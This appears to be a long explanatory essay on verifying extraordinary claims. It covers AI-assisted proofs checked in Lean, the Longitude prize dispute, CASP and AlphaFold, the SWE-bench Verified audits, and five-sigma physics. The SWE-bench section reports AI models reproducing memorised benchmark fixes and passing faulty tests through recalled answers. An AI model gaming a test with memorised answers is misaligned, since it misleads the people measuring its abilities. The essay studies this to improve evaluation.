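| Lean's official kernel | No | Accepted every file; a second run, on the exported proof, was unfinished |
| nanoda | No | Accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | In progress | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Yes | Accepted the exported proof in just over three minutes |
| con-ron | Yes, through con-leche | An older version could not process one definition in the proof and gave no verdict |

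The communities listed con-ron among the checkers they had used when they issued their statement the next day.

The checks are not fully independent. Claude helped to find the proof, wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's supervision, and ran Sutherland's checks. Lean's official kernel also checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let through a faulty consistency proof. Even so, for the Riemann proof to be wrong, con-leche would need a bug that lets through this particular proof, and the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, all older than con-leche, would have to make the same error. The newsletter Understanding AI wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. This leaves out the possibility that the theorem was stated incorrectly, which no kernel could detect, but that possibility is remote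 because the statement is one well-studied line of Mathlib.

### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September, ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI claimed to have solved another of the Clay problems, and gave outsiders much less to check. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity after some 88 hours of work.

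Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result had passed a formal check in Lean, which gave mathematicians confidence in it. Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had announced the result on a press call without publishing the proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, said he had not seen it. Both reports can be true, but if only OpenAI has the code, everyone else has to take its word on all four of Buzzard's criteria, including whether the theorem it proved is the one Clay posed.

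Buckmaster and Alpöge had published preprints on three related sets of fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The preprints came with Lean code that anyone could run. On 20 November the two announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem itself, which was stronger than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI. Hardly anyone noticed, because Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on the same day.

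The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", and in December it still referred to "claims" of a solution. Its rules gave it no reason to commit itself sooner, but its caution about the written arguments is also sensible, because Lean code does not certify the paper that comes with it. Buzzard looked at the 290 papers from OpenAI's October release that came with code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main formal result is a narrower corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers from the release because of a sign error, and none of them had a formal proof.

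### Masullo's draft

Alessandro Maria Masullo developed a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement but had not finished writing it up. Ravi Vakil of Stanford made it public a few hours after Alpöge released his own proof. The draft is 900 pages long, and mathematicians were still working through it in late November.

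The Lean certificate does not help Masullo's readers much in checking his proof. They can now be confident that his conclusion is true, but Kempe's conclusion about map colouring was also true, and his proof was wrong. With the conclusion certified, nobody can hope to refute the draft by finding a zero in the wrong place, so readers have to find any gap in the argument itself. If the draft survives, it will be an independent second proof, which mathematicians value, and one that people can read.

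### Does a proof that nobody understands close a problem?

Nobody involved in certifying Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis claimed to understand it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Mathematicians disagree less about whether the proof is correct than about whether they wanted more than a correct proof.

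The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof and congratulated Alpöge on it. Xataka reports that Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of something being amiss was "approximately zero". On this view, the Riemann hypothesis is the question of whether certain zeros lie on a line, and the answer is yes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the certificate as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now. Number theorists have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the certificate is enough for them to drop that assumption without knowing how the proof works.

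The four colour theorem is a useful precedent for this side. Appel and Haken's proof depends on a computer to check far more cases than anyone could check by hand, and mathematicians count the problem as solved. But people understood the method Appel and Haken used to reduce all possible maps to a finite list, and the computer only had to check the list. People still have to work out the method in Alpöge's proof.

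The Clay Mathematics Institute wants a proof to be understood as well as correct. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and then described an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The Institute acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but maintained that their principles still hold and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

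Other mathematicians had given reasons for wanting to understand a proof. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March, months before the proof, that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. When Alpöge announced his result, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* that a proof that is both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics whose connections had only been partial. In 1994, Thurston thought that the unease over the four colour theorem came from a desire to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

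These are good reasons to keep working on the proof, but weak reasons to call the Riemann hypothesis open. Mathematicians in 2027 know that the hypothesis is true, though they may well not understand why. Clay intended its prize to encourage both proof and understanding, which was reasonable while a proof that convinced experts nearly always taught them something. It can wait for that understanding before awarding the prize without casting doubt on whether the hypothesis is true.

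Correctness and understanding are harder to separate when a formal statement is long. Nobody has to understand Alpöge's 17 million lines to know what they prove, because a number theorist can read the statement in a minute. With the Hodge conjecture, somebody would have to understand thousands of lines of definitions well enough to confirm that they mean what they should. Until then, it would be unclear what question a valid proof had settled.

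Work on explaining the Riemann proof began almost at once. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the computer checks and found no errors. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he had also published a draft explanation of the methods by 22 November, when Clay's website still listed the problem as unsolved.

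## Prizes and blind contests

The Clay Mathematics Institute pays for a proof only after mathematicians have accepted it. The alternative is to set a test in advance and let anyone try to pass it. The British Parliament did this in 1714 for finding a ship's longitude at sea, and biologists have done it every two years since 1994 for predicting a protein's shape. Organisers who set the test first have to define success before they know who will benefit, which makes it harder to change the standard to favour or disadvantage a particular entrant.

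A prize or blind contest needs a measurable target, such as a maximum error in miles, and a trial whose answer entrants cannot learn beforehand, since otherwise they can fit their methods to it. It also needs a judge with no stake in the result and a rule for settling disputes, because entrants tend to read the terms in their own favour and organisers sometimes find that a winning entry is not quite what they wanted. Britain's Longitude Act of 1714 set a good target but handled judging and disputes badly. Cryptographic competitions also invite entrants to attack one another's designs.

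### The Longitude Act

A sailor can work out latitude, the distance north or south of the equator, from the height of the sun at noon. Longitude, the position east or west, is harder because it depends on the difference between the time on the ship and the time at the home port. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if it is noon on the ship and 2 p.m. at the home port, the ship is 30 degrees west of home.

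A navigator can find the ship's local time from the sun, but also needs the time at home. One way to get it is to carry a clock that keeps home time. Another is to observe the moon's position among the stars, or an eclipse of one of Jupiter's moons, and look up when the same event was due at home. In 1714 no clock kept good enough time on a rolling ship, and astronomers could not predict the moon's position accurately enough.

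The Act set three rewards, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors* transcribes from the original. The last column gives the clock error that would cause each error in position at the equator.

| Reward | Largest error in position | Equivalent clock error |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | One degree, or 60 geographical miles | 4 minutes |
| £15,000 | Two thirds of a degree, or 40 miles | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
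| £20,000 | Half a degree, or 30 miles | 2 minutes |

To win the largest reward, a clock had to gain or lose less than three seconds a day on average over a six-week voyage. According to *The Longitude Reward*, half the money was due when a majority of the judges agreed that the method worked up to 80 miles from shore, and the other half when it worked on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies.

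The Act also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea", as quoted in Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*. People can disagree about whether a method is practicable, whereas a judge can measure miles. A device that works once, in the hands of the man who built it, is useful to the ship that carries it but may be no use to a navy with hundreds of ships.

The Longitude Act of 1714 named 24 judges, the Commissioners of Longitude, but gave them no staff or premises. In *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude*, Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) argue that Parliament never meant to create a standing committee. The first recorded meeting was in 1737, 23 years after the Act, and by then there was a clock that merited discussion.

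### Harrison's watch

John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, built that clock. In 1736 he took it to Lisbon and back on navy ships. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, as they neared England he correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. The Commissioners agreed to pay him £500 towards a better clock. He spent more than twenty years on two more large clocks, but neither satisfied him. He then changed to a timekeeper that historians call H4, which looked like an oversized pocket watch.

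Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in the winter of 1761. An article in Ocean Navigator shows how much the error usually given in histories, 5.1 seconds slow on arrival, depends on assumptions. James Short, an ally of the Harrisons, calculated that the watch was more than three minutes out, which was too much for the top reward. He then corrected for its rate, the amount it normally gained or lost each day. At Portsmouth it had lost 24 seconds in nine days, or about 2.7 seconds a day. That rate adds up to about 216 seconds over the 81 days between setting the watch and checking it in Jamaica, and subtracting this loss left an error of 5.1 seconds.

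Correcting for a steady rate is legitimate, and navigators later did so routinely. But the Harrisons had not declared a rate before the voyage, so the judges could not know whether the Harrisons would have chosen a different one if the result had been different. The rate measurement was also sensitive to small errors, since a mistake of one second over the nine days at Portsmouth becomes nine seconds over 81 days.

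The judges also needed Jamaica's true longitude, which nobody knew precisely. Charts and manuals of the time disagreed by up to half a minute of clock time. Short's value was about nine seconds out, which would turn his 5.1 seconds into 14.1. That would still have been an excellent result, but the Commissioners decided the trial was insufficient. Jonathan Betts, a curator at the National Maritime Museum, agrees with them on the main point and calls the trial "next to useless" without an established rate.

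The second trial was better designed. In September 1763 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne sailed for Barbados to establish the island's longitude from Jupiter's moons. His ship also carried two rival methods: Tobias Mayer's tables of the moon and Christopher Irwin's marine chair, a seat meant to let an observer use a telescope at sea (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2013). William Harrison followed with H4 in 1764. This time the Harrisons had prepared a scale of temperature corrections.

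John Harrison's watch H4 was 39.2 seconds out at Barbados, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude found* converts to 9.8 miles. The limit for the full reward was 30 miles. The judges checked the watch against observations of Jupiter's moons, which, according to HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies*, placed the island 8.77 miles from its true position. Even if the two errors had added together, the total would have been less than 19 miles, and H4 would still have passed.

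### Moving the target

In February 1765 the Commissioners accepted that H4 had met the strictest limit in the Act, but they did not recommend paying Harrison the full £20,000. He would get £10,000 once he explained how the watch worked, and the rest, less what he had already received, once other makers showed they could build similar ones. Parliament made these terms law that May.

Harrison thought this was cheating. An account written from his side, most probably by Short according to Cambridge Digital Library, accuses the Commissioners of imposing "new restrictions" on him that nobody had thought of in 1714. They insisted on "experimental exhibitions" of his method but never explained the phrase to his satisfaction. He stormed out of one meeting, saying he would not comply while he had a drop of English blood in his body.

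Harrison also objected to the judges. Maskelyne worked on finding longitude from the moon, the main rival method, and had run the trial in Barbados. In 1765 he became Astronomer Royal, which made him a Commissioner. The following year he received H4 for a ten-month test at Greenwich, where it performed badly. The Barbados result, which Maskelyne had helped to produce, was in Harrison's favour, but Harrison's suspicion was still reasonable because no entrant should have to rely on a competitor's honesty.

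H4's rate came into question again during the Greenwich test. Maskelyne reported that the watch gained nearly 20 seconds a day from the start, in a passage that Harrison quotes in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*. Maskelyne suggested that taking the watch apart and reassembling it had changed its rate. The Board had recently required Harrison to explain its construction on oath to Maskelyne and six appointed experts, so this disclosure may have spoiled the test that followed. If Maskelyne was right, cleaning and repair by other people could also change the rate of such watches, which would make them harder to rely on at sea.

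The other reading of the dispute is that the Act required a method, and Harrison had supplied a single watch that took him decades to develop and that nobody else had yet reproduced. A mediocre watch could also pass one voyage by luck. If its error is equally likely to be anything up to ten minutes either way, it will come within two minutes on one voyage in five. The Board could not tell from the Barbados voyage alone whether the result was luck, or whether anyone less skilled than Harrison could make such a watch.

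Later history supports the Board's concern. The watchmaker Larcum Kendall did copy H4, and James Cook took the copy into the Pacific. Harrison also made a second watch of the same design. But these timekeepers stayed very expensive, and ships adopted them widely only in the early nineteenth century, after other makers had simplified them. Baker and colleagues, in *Time Trials*, write that the chronometer became a stable technology during the five decades after the Board's dealings with Harrison. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, adds that navigators used clocks alongside other methods. On Cook's voyages, they estimated their position from speed and course for a few days at a time, checked it with the clock every few weeks, and used the moon to reset the clock.

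The Board of Longitude was right to want copies of Harrison's timekeeper, but it should have asked for them sooner. Parliament could have required in the 1714 Act that a second maker reproduce any winning device, and Harrison could then have planned for this, perhaps by training someone. Because the demand came after he had passed the Act's only numerical test, even a fair-minded entrant would have found it hard to distinguish from an excuse to withhold the prize.

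Harrison appealed to King George III, and in 1773 Parliament paid him a further large sum for his services to the nation, though less than he thought he was owed. In Beauchamp's terms this was negotiation closure, because everyone could accept the payment without agreeing whether Harrison had met the conditions of the Act. Cook had not yet come home with the best evidence that a copy worked. Parliament replaced the Act a year later. According to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks, the new one halved the rewards and described in great detail the trials a timekeeper had to pass.

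### A contest with unpublished answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene quickly and cheaply. Finding the shape can take months or years, usually by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein or imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope. So for decades they tried to compute the shape from the sequence.

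A researcher who tests a structure-prediction program on proteins with known shapes can keep adjusting it until it gets them right, and learn very little about how it will do on the next one. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, avoids this by using shapes that nobody has published. Experimental laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have just solved or are about to solve, and the organisers release only the sequences. Research groups normally have three weeks to send in predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. In the fourteenth round, held in 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries submitted more than 67,000 predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

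The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They find the percentage of these atoms that they can bring within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right position, then the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and take the average:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

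For example, if 72% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 92% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 90.5. A prediction with one badly misplaced loop can still score well, because the loop's atoms count as misses no matter how far off they are. The overall fold is usually right at scores above 50.

A perfect prediction would not score 100, because experimental structures contain errors too. In earlier rounds, the best predictions had scored about 90 on the easiest proteins, where modellers could copy from a close relative of known shape. The organisers took this as roughly the highest score anyone could expect, and treated predictions above it as competitive with experiment. CASP pays no prize, so nobody had to make this figure a contractual pass mark or had reason to start a legal dispute over a score of 89.

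The best predictions for the hardest proteins scored a little above 60 in 2018 and about 85 in 2020. Nearly all of that improvement came from AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median score of 92.4 across 92 domains, which are separately folding parts of proteins. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of them. Other groups did better on only four targets.

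DeepMind's staff intervened by hand in a few cases. For instance, the network handled long chains badly, so they predicted a very long RNA polymerase in pieces and reassembled it. The contest was still blind, because they did not know the answers and relied on the network's own estimates of its accuracy.

### When the reference is wrong

Predictions were now so accurate that the assessors, like the Commissioners in the Jamaica trial, also had to question the measurements they were judging against. In earlier rounds they could safely blame nearly any mismatch on the prediction. Two of AlphaFold 2's worst scores were for proteins that experimenters had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance, which infers distances between atoms. For one of these, the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the published structure did. In seven other targets, 64 of the 105 amino acids where prediction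 and experiment disagreed were close to neighbouring molecules in the crystal. The crystal had probably pushed them into a shape they would not have in a cell.

Good predictions also helped experimenters determine structures. An X-ray pattern does not contain enough information to reconstruct a molecule directly, so crystallographers often start from a rough model and test whether it explains the pattern. Three laboratories used CASP predictions as starting models to solve structures they had been unable to solve. Using a prediction this way tests it fairly independently of GDT_TS, because a wrong model does not normally lead to a structure that explains the X-ray data. The assessors included this test in their evaluation, and Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021), in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, applied it to AlphaFold 2's models.

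Another exercise in 2020 showed how much the contest depends on experimentally determined structures. CASP's participants predicted the shapes of ten coronavirus proteins that nobody had yet determined, then used the field's methods for estimating accuracy to pick the best models. The methods hardly agreed. When experimenters later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate, but only one method had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. A vote among the methods would have rejected AlphaFold's models, because many of them favoured models that resembled the others, and AlphaFold's did not.

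### Which problem AlphaFold solved

The organisers wrote that the problem of computing a protein's structure from its sequence "is solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins". In November 2020, DeepMind had already announced a solution to a fifty-year-old grand challenge. The organisers' verdict carries more weight because they had no product to promote, but headlines can easily omit their qualification. "Single" excludes groups of proteins that work together, and "ordered" excludes proteins, or parts of them, that have no fixed shape.

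Some critics objected that the "protein folding problem" had always meant more than predicting the final shape. They argued that a real protein folds without using the sequences of its evolutionary relatives, whereas AlphaFold 2 takes those sequences as input. The organisers replied that accuracy on the hardest targets no longer depended on how many related sequences were available. DeepMind's larger tests did find that accuracy dropped when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, although some predictions from a single sequence were still very accurate.

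The critics also wanted to know how a protein folds. A well-known 1968 paper argued that a protein has far too many possible shapes to find the right one by trial and error, so it must follow a specific pathway. Many biologists concluded that a solution would have to describe that pathway. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider the argument a fallacy, because a protein loses energy as it folds and this is enough to guide it, much as a ball can reach the bottom of a bowl without following a marked route. They point out that biologists have designed many proteins without designing a pathway, and that these proteins fold successfully.

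That reply shows that one can predict a protein's shape without knowing the pathway, but it does not explain how proteins fold. That remains a separate question, and it matters for diseases in which proteins misfold. CASP had measured only the final shape since it began, as it had promised. But people who hear that "protein folding" is solved may think the harder question is no longer open, a danger that Pinch and Bijker called redefinition.

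The organisers also reported in their paper that progress on complexes, in which several proteins fit together, had been small in 2020, and that several targets were hard because the proteins change shape when they bind. In the 2022 round, groups that had adapted AlphaFold 2 did far better on complexes, and in 2024 DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which also models proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Predictions are still less reliable for complexes than for single chains, particularly where an antibody binds its target.

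Predicting how proteins move is further behind, partly because there is little to test predictions against. Crystallography normally gives one still picture, and CASP's organisers noted in 2021 that the field lacked experimental data for judging predictions of flexible proteins. Newer programs generate a range of shapes for the same protein, but a blind contest can be run only if a laboratory has measured the true range. Data on the folding process are even scarcer. So neither question is settled in 2026, and nobody could yet run a contest that settled them as convincingly as CASP did for single chains.

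AlphaFold 2 also led to a dispute about disclosure, like the Board of Longitude's. CASP expects speakers at its conference to describe their methods about as fully as a published paper would, and DeepMind did not do so in 2020. Many academics were annoyed, but CASP had no prize money to withhold, as the Board had with its £10,000. DeepMind published the full method and much of its code the next year. By then, only months after the contest, a second group, led by David Baker in Seattle, had reported similar accuracy with its own deep-learning system.

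### Benchmarks that wear out

CASP needs new experimental structures for every round. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is much cheaper because developers can reuse it for every new AI system. But its answers may leak, and any faults in it remain until someone looks for them. Progress also tends to stall as scores approach the maximum, which is called saturation. It then becomes hard to tell whether the remaining failures come from errors in the system or in the test.

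SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI model gets a description of a bug or a missing feature and must change the code to address it. The model passes if its code satisfies hidden tests, most of which the project's own programmers wrote when they fixed the same problem. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three experts on each task, and removed the bad ones.

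In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks despite the earlier review.

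In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three faults.

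The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, not to all 500. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only a few points more than the best models. Most of the 19% those models missed would then be due to mistakes in the test's design rather than to what AI could not yet do.

The other problem was that models had been trained on the answers, because the projects are public and AI companies train their models on public code. To find out what models could recall, OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced both for one task when given only the task's identification number. The prompting model had access to the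 answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that the prompts had not revealed too much.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added this setting in about version 4.1. A faulty test like this favours a model that has memorised the original fix over one that solves the problem as described. A rising score may then reflect the training data more than programming ability.

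OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten of those 80 points must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks are too lenient and pass incomplete work (false acceptance), while others reject good work. A single percentage score does not show how often either error occurs.

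OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately. This should reduce leaks, but outsiders cannot inspect a private test for the kind of faults these audits found. A company that enters a test it wrote also has the conflict of interest of which Harrison accused Maskelyne. CASP can keep its answers secret during the contest and publish everything afterwards because it never reuses its questions. To do the same, a coding benchmark would need a steady supply of new problems from people who do not sell the models.

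## Replication and statistical thresholds

Assessors in a blind contest such as CASP can check predictions against results a laboratory has already measured, but no such answer exists when a laboratory claims to have found something new. Physicists usually want a separate experiment to find the same effect, and evidence that chance alone would very rarely produce it.

### The Higgs boson

In 1964 theorists proposed the Higgs boson as part of an explanation of how other elementary particles get their mass, but could not predict the boson's own mass. Physicists looked for it by colliding protons in the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva. A Higgs boson decays almost at once, sometimes into two photons, and physicists can calculate its mass from the photons' energies and directions. Ordinary collisions also produce pairs of photons, but the masses calculated from those pairs are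 spread smoothly over a wide range. A new particle would add a bump to this distribution at the particle's mass.

Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, built detectors of different designs and analysed their own data. In 2011 both saw a small excess of events at about the same mass. According to ATLAS's paper, *Observation of a New Particle* (2012), the team settled its methods for two types of decay before looking at the new data from 2012. For a third type, it hid the data in the mass range where the Higgs boson might appear until its predictions for ordinary collisions matched the counts in other samples. This practice, called blinding, stops analysts from choosing rules, perhaps without noticing, that enlarge the excess they hope to see.

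The ATLAS and CMS teams announced their results in July 2012, and their published papers gave significances of 5.9 and 5.0 sigma, respectively. The two experiments shared an accelerator and much of the theory of ordinary collisions, so they were not completely independent. But a bad sensor in one detector could not produce a bump at the same mass in the other's data. ATLAS claimed only to have found a new particle compatible with the Higgs boson. Physicists began to call it a Higgs boson in 2013, after measuring more of its properties.

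### What five sigma means

Sigma, or the standard deviation, measures how much a number normally varies by chance. If ordinary collisions produce 10,000 events of some kind on average, sigma is about 100, the square root of 10,000. A count of 10,500 is therefore five sigma too high. The chance of a fluctuation at least that large is

p = 1 − Φ(5) ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻⁷

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than x sigma above its average. This is about 1 in 3.5 million. It is a one-sided probability, because it counts only upward fluctuations.

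Physicists calculate p by assuming that there is no particle, so p is not the chance that the particle does not exist, though it is easily mistaken for that. *Higgs in a box* (2022), an account of the discovery, warns against this mistake, but its description of 1 in 3.5 million as the chance that a signal is only a fluctuation comes close to it.

A five-sigma result can favour the absence of a new particle. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) gives an example in which ordinary processes should produce 10 events on average and a new particle would raise the average to 100. A count of 31 events is more than five sigma above 10, but it is over a hundred million times more probable if the average is 10 than if it is 100. Such a result would be a reason to suspect that both predictions are wrong.

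### Why physicists demand so much

The five-sigma threshold dates from the 1960s, when physicists found new particles by looking for bumps in graphs. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces it to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A four-sigma fluctuation has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so chance alone would produce about three a year, but a five-sigma fluctuation only about once in 35 years.

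People were also poor judges of bumps in graphs. A program called GAME hid a physicist's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first physicist to try it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

A fluctuation at one particular mass may be very unlikely, but a fluctuation somewhere in a wide range of masses is much more likely. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. They call the first probability local and the second global, and the ratio of global to local is the trial factor. For the ATLAS result, the local probability was 1.7 in a billion. The search covered masses from 110 to 600 GeV (a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV), which made the global probability about a hundred times larger and reduced the significance from 5.9 sigma to 5.1.

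For a search with one unknown mass, the trial factor is roughly

1 + N √(π/2) Z

where Z is the local significance in sigma and N is the effective number of separate places where a fluctuation could appear. Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells showed how to estimate N by running the whole search on about a hundred simulated data sets that contain no new particle. In their example N was 5.58. At five sigma this gives a trial factor of about 36, so the global probability is about 1 in 97,000, or 4.3 sigma.

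It is less clear how much counts as "elsewhere". A student may count one graph, but the head of the laboratory could count every graph that anyone there has drawn. Nobody formally corrects for the whole laboratory. The high threshold is meant to cover it, but physicists normally apply the threshold to the local figure, so part of the margin has to cover the search itself. Grosso and colleagues would apply the threshold to the global figure instead.

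Louis Lyons argued in 2013 that using one threshold for every search makes little sense. He suggested three sigma for a process that established theory predicts, five for the Higgs boson, and more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. A surprising claim starts with lower odds, so it needs stronger evidence to become probable. Lyons also thought it might be worth checking whether five-sigma claims turn out to be false less often than four-sigma ones.

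### Faster-than-light neutrinos

Sigma accounts for chance and for the errors a team has thought to include. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos sent 730 km through the Earth's crust, from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team put its total uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, which made the result six sigma. The measurement used more than 15,000 neutrino events, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

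The physicists had looked for a mistake for months before the announcement, and they asked outsiders to help. In November they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, so they knew more exactly when each neutrino had left. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive early, but the repeat relied on the same timing equipment.

The team disclosed the main fault in February 2012, five months after the announcement. A fibre-optic cable that carried the time signal to OPERA's main clock was not properly plugged in. The signal reached the clock late, so the clock ran behind and gave each neutrino too early an arrival time. A second fault in the clock had partly hidden the first. In March, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* that measurements from another detector at Gran Sasso, with its own timing equipment,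 showed no difference from the speed of light. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) reported the same result in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, after OPERA repeated its measurement that year with a dedicated beam.

Lyons notes that a five-sigma result is only 2.5 sigma if the team has underestimated an error of this kind by a factor of two. A higher threshold gives limited protection. With the same stated uncertainty, a fault that made neutrinos seem 90 nanoseconds early would have produced a nine-sigma result and passed even Lyons's stricter test. Collecting more neutrinos would not have helped either, because the cable delayed the clock by the same amount every time.

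### Dust in the BICEP2 signal

BICEP2 was a telescope at the South Pole that observed the microwave radiation left over from the early universe. In March 2014 its team reported a swirling pattern in the polarisation of that radiation, at more than five sigma. They attributed it to gravitational waves, ripples in space, from a burst of expansion just after the Big Bang. However, dust in our galaxy also gives off polarised microwaves and can produce the same pattern.

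Observing at several frequencies can separate the two sources, because dust becomes relatively brighter as the frequency rises. BICEP2 observed only at 150 GHz. The Keck Array, a set of similar telescopes at the same site, also detected the signal, and *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) found no reason to trust either instrument more than the other. But the replication could only confirm that there was a signal, not identify its source, because the Keck data were from the same patch of sky at the same frequency.

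Outside physicists had begun to question the result by May 2014, when *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* (2014) re-examined it, allowing for uncertainty about the dust. In September, the Planck satellite team published measurements of dust in the relevant part of the sky. Planck was less sensitive there than BICEP2 but had measured polarisation at seven frequencies. The two teams then combined their data. In February 2015, about eleven months after the announcement, *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) reported strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for the gravitational waves.

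### The experimenter's regress

OPERA's critics had a good idea of how fast neutrinos should travel, so they knew roughly what a working experiment would show. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute in which physicists had no such guide. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed to have detected gravitational waves. His detector was a large aluminium bar hung in a vacuum, with crystals on it that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. He compared the signals from bars in different places, because a gravitational wave would shake all of them while a passing lorry would shake only one.

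Weber reported about seven signals a day. Many physicists were sceptical, since sources strong enough to produce them would soon use up the matter in the universe. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. But *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's account, points out that Weber criticised all six experiments and that his own critics found fault with five of them.

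To find out whether gravitational waves reach the Earth in detectable amounts, a physicist has to build a good detector. But a detector is good only if it gets the right result, and the physicist needs a good detector to know what the right result is. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) traces it to the skill that experiments require. Written instructions can't cover everything, so people normally judge whether an experiment was done properly by its result. This works for a laser, because everyone agrees on what a working laser does.

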